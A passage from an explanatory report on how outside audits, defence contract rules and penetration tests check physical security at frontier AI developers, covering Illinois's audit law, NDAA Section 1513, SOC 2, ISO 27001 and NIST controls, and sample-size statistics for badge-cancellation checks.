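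Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed between the chambers before the governor signed the final act, requires an auditor who has experience with frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may read the unredacted documents, though the developer can require that this happen on its premises and that no notes leave the building.

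The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A vague framework gives the auditor little to test compliance against, but a detailed assessment of internal controls could still draw attention to the vagueness.

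Fines under the state laws are small for companies of this size. The most that Illinois can impose for a repeated violation is $3 million, about the cost of employing a few dozen guards for a year. The EU's limit of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. A company is more likely to fear the publicity or a customer's reaction to the audit than a state fine.

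### Defence contracts and a voluntary accord

The United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the yearly defence policy act, requires the Pentagon to write a framework of "cybersecurity and physical security standards" for the AI it acquires. The framework must address insider threats, and it covers source code and details of research methods as well as model weights. Companies that develop, store or host such AI will have to follow it. For the most capable systems, its strictest requirements should provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

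The act sets no deadline for the framework, but it requires the Pentagon to update Congress within 180 days, so the update was due in mid-June 2026. It also requires the Pentagon to weigh the security gained against any slowdown in AI development, so the final rules could be fairly mild.

*CMMC for AI?* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the requirements are meant to become part of defence contract rules and the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors. Section 1513 sets no fine, but a contractor that breaks the rules can lose its contract. If it falsely claims to comply, the government can also sue it under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

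Two other parts of the act concern the government's own work. The United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a policy for securing AI inside the Pentagon. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. Private developers don't have to follow that guidance, but they may find it useful because the agency knows more than they do about how foreign intelligence services work.

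On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House in which, according to AP, they agreed to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Its effect on physical security depends on whether the companies ask their auditors to inspect the buildings.

### Who writes the controls

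An audit checks what a company does against a written list of requirements, so the result depends on who wrote the list and how strict it is. Three lists are common, and two companies described as "certified" may have met very different requirements.

| | Who writes the controls | What the outsider does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The company, to meet criteria from AICPA, the American accountants' institute | An accounting firm tests the controls | A detailed report, usually confidential |
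| ISO 27001 | International standards bodies; the company may leave controls out if it gives reasons | A certification body checks records, interviews staff and visits sites | A certificate valid for three years, with yearly checks |
| NIST SP 800-53 | NIST; the company or agency fills in details | An assessor examines records, interviews staff and tests equipment | Evidence for an official who decides whether to approve a system |

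The SOC 2 criteria require a company to restrict physical access to its facilities to authorised people, but let the company decide how. Its rules might say that a manager approves each new badge for the data hall and that security staff cancel a leaver's badge within 24 hours. The auditor then tests whether staff followed those rules. If the rules allowed a week to cancel badges, a badge that stayed active for six days after its holder left would pass.

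The 2022 edition of ISO 27001 lists 93 controls, of which 14 are physical, including controls on the perimeter, entry, monitoring, work in secure areas, clear desks, cabling and the disposal of equipment. The standard mainly requires a company to assess its risks and manage them systematically. A certificate is therefore evidence that the company has considered its physical security, but not that its doors would delay a foreign intelligence service.

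The NIST catalogue is more detailed. Its physical controls require an organisation to keep a list of authorised people, verify them at each entry point, escort visitors, look after keys and review access logs. However, it lets each organisation decide some details, such as how often to review the log, so an organisation that does this every three months can satisfy the same control as one that does it daily.

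A certificate's scope matters as much as the controls it covers. A developer that rents servers may leave the provider's doors out of its own SOC 2 report, an exclusion auditors call a carve-out. A customer who wants to know about those doors must also ask for the provider's report. Similarly, a certificate for a chatbot sold to businesses needn't cover the office where researchers develop the next model, even though that model's unreleased weights may be more valuable.

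### One visit or a whole year

SOC 2 reports come in two types. For Type 1, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitable and in place on a particular date. For Type 2, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months. Type 2 takes more work but is much more useful for assessing door security, because a company can repair a faulty lock the day before an auditor visits, but it can't easily change the records from earlier months.

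Suppose security staff cancel leavers' badges promptly for eleven months of the year, but nobody does so in December because the responsible employee is on holiday. An auditor who visits in March finds a sensible procedure and no obvious problem. If people leave at an even rate, a random sample of 25 leavers from the whole year has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one from December ($1 - (11/12)^{25}$). The chance is zero if the report covers only January to June.

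Even a Type 2 audit relies mostly on records, whose accuracy depends on what staff enter. At Y-12, a fixed camera stayed broken for about six months while official ratings remained high. An auditor might have missed this by asking only for the repair policy, but would probably have noticed it after asking for every camera's repair dates.

An audit also describes the past. A report for the year to September may reach a customer in December. For the months since then, the company often writes a letter to say that nothing important has changed, but the auditor hasn't tested that claim.

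### Two lines on a checklist

RAND's checklist of 19 security controls for model weights leaves much for an auditor to add. Two of the controls are physical: limiting entry to areas with sensitive data to authorised people, and using "badge systems, guards, and surveillance" to control physical access.

The checklist is a reasonable reminder for a company that has overlooked physical access control, but an auditor who accepts a "yes" without checking further learns only that the equipment exists. Google could have ticked the second item in the week when a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge, since the entrance had a badge reader and a camera. Y-12 could have ticked both items on the night of the break-in.

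To find out whether it works, the auditor has to turn each line into questions with checkable answers. For the authorised-people control, the auditor could ask the manager of each person on the server floor list whether that person still needs access. For the badge system, the auditor could compare the names in one day's log with the faces on the camera footage. For the guards, the auditor could select past alarms and ask when somebody looked at each one and what they found. None of this requires new technology, though comparing faces takes time and raises privacy questions.

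### Twenty-five leavers' badges

An auditor rarely checks every record. Suppose a company says it cancels each badge within a day of its owner leaving. The auditor randomly picks 25 people who have left, a common sample size for routine controls, and finds that the company cancelled all 25 badges on time. This supports the company's claim, but the company may still have missed the deadline for badges outside the sample.

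If the company is late in a share $p$ of all cases, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains no late case is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The auditor wants the largest $p$ that the clean sample doesn't rule out. At 95 per cent confidence, this is the value at which a clean sample would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^{25} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/25} \approx 0.113$$

The company could therefore be late with up to 11 per cent of its leavers. If 1,000 people left during the year, about 110 of them might have kept a working badge for longer than promised. (The figure assumes that the sample is a small part of the total. If only 100 people left, up to nine could have had a late cancellation.)

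Eleven per cent is the upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. But a sample of 25 quite often misses moderate problems. The auditor will find no late cases in the sample 28 per cent of the time if the company is late in one case in 20, and 60 per cent of the time if it is late in one case in 50.

Larger samples help slowly:

| Leavers checked, none late | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
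| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If an auditor finds that one of the 25 badges was cancelled late, the possible failure rate rises to almost 18 per cent, and the reason for the delay may apply to other cases. A typing mistake may not matter much, but it is a serious problem if the personnel department never tells security staff about people who leave at short notice, because they include people the company has just dismissed.

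Checking every active badge against the full list of people who have left is better than sampling. A computer can do this in seconds, so the company could run the check every night and the auditor could check the program. Sampling makes sense when a person has to judge each case, such as whether a guard handled an alarm properly.

Both methods depend on the list of leavers. Contractors may be missing from it because they work for another firm, which may forget to report that they have left. An auditor should therefore also take active badges and check whether each owner still works there. Neither check would have flagged Ding's badge, which was supposed to be active because it belonged to a current employee.

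### Hired intruders

In a physical penetration test, the company hires testers who try to get into the building, often without most staff knowing, and then report how far they got. Testers can find a way in even when an auditor's sample of records shows that staff follow the procedure, for example through a loading bay left unlocked at lunchtime.

One successful break-in proves that there is a way in, but failed attempts prove much less. By the same formula, a success rate of up to 45 per cent is still possible after five failures. The testers may also have lacked the money or patience of a real attacker. A company with an excellent test result should ask how many attempts the testers made and which routes they were not allowed to try.

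The law often imposes those restrictions. Entering a building under a false pretext can be trespass or burglary unless someone with the authority to allow it has done so. In September 2019 police in Iowa arrested two testers from the security company Coalfire inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county owned the building, and the sheriff didn't accept that the state could authorise a break-in there. The testers spent the night in jail, and prosecutors didn't drop the charges until January 2020.

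An AI developer in a rented data centre could easily make the same mistake. It can authorise a test of its own cage, but not of the landlord's fence, the lobby or another tenant's equipment. Both the developer and the landlord need to sign the authorisation, and the other tenants may object, since their servers are in the same hall.

Safety is a bigger problem at sites with armed guards, such as Y-12, because an unannounced test there could get someone killed. A careful test therefore includes arrangements like these:

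1. The company and the building's owner agree in writing on the sites, the dates and the methods, and rule out anything that could injure people or damage equipment.
2. A few managers know about the test, and at least one of them can reach the guards immediately at any hour.
3. The testers carry a letter of authorisation and identify themselves as soon as a guard challenges them.
4. They stop at an agreed point, for example in front of a server rack, without touching a running machine.
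5. Afterwards the company records which alarms went off, who responded and how long it took, and repeats the test once it has made repairs.

The managers who know about the test have to keep it secret, or the guards will be unusually alert. At sites with armed guards, it may be safer to announce the exercise and replace the weapons with harmless ones, as American nuclear plants do. The company then learns how well the guards fight off an attack, but not whether they would notice one on an ordinary night.

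Few rules require staged break-ins. The EU code calls for frequent staged attacks on physical as well as network access, but only "as appropriate" to the risk. RAND includes staged break-ins from SL3 up. NIST's catalogue lists tests of a building's entrances as optional, and the Illinois audit doesn't mention them. A company may therefore have a clean audit without ever having staged a break-in.

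### What three developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. The audits behind these presumably include some checks on doors, but the companies share the detailed SOC 2 reports with customers under confidentiality agreements. Their published safety policies address weights more directly but give little detail about physical security.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 listed physical security, encryption and limits on access to weights among the ways to protect its most capable models. It also called for independent testing by expert attackers and a "sampling-based audit" of whether the controls worked. That month, the company announced that it had introduced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve certain access to weights. However, the policy did not require these controls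 to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now relies more on published roadmaps and risk reports.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 provides for regular outside audits and public summaries of the findings. Its security measures are mainly digital. The company's privacy policy gives more detail about physical access and discloses the fingerprint readers. OpenAI plans to have outside assessors work within the company, but nothing in the plan suggests that they will test the entrances.

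Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 uses RAND's scale. It recommends protection roughly in line with SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. It does not report any outside confirmation that Google's buildings meet these levels. Google Cloud describes its data centres in much more detail, but says little about the offices where researchers work.

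None of the three seems to have published the results of a physical penetration test, the share of door alarms that somebody checks, or the time it takes to cancel the badge of someone who has left. They also don't say which buildings their certificates cover. A thief would gain little from knowing that a company cancels 99 per cent of badges within a day, or that it staged 12 break-ins last year and caught the testers in 10.

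Outsiders may learn a little more from the Illinois audits, which start in 2028. If a developer's framework promises specific controls on entry, the auditor will have to say whether the developer substantially kept that promise. The developer can still redact the details before publishing the report.
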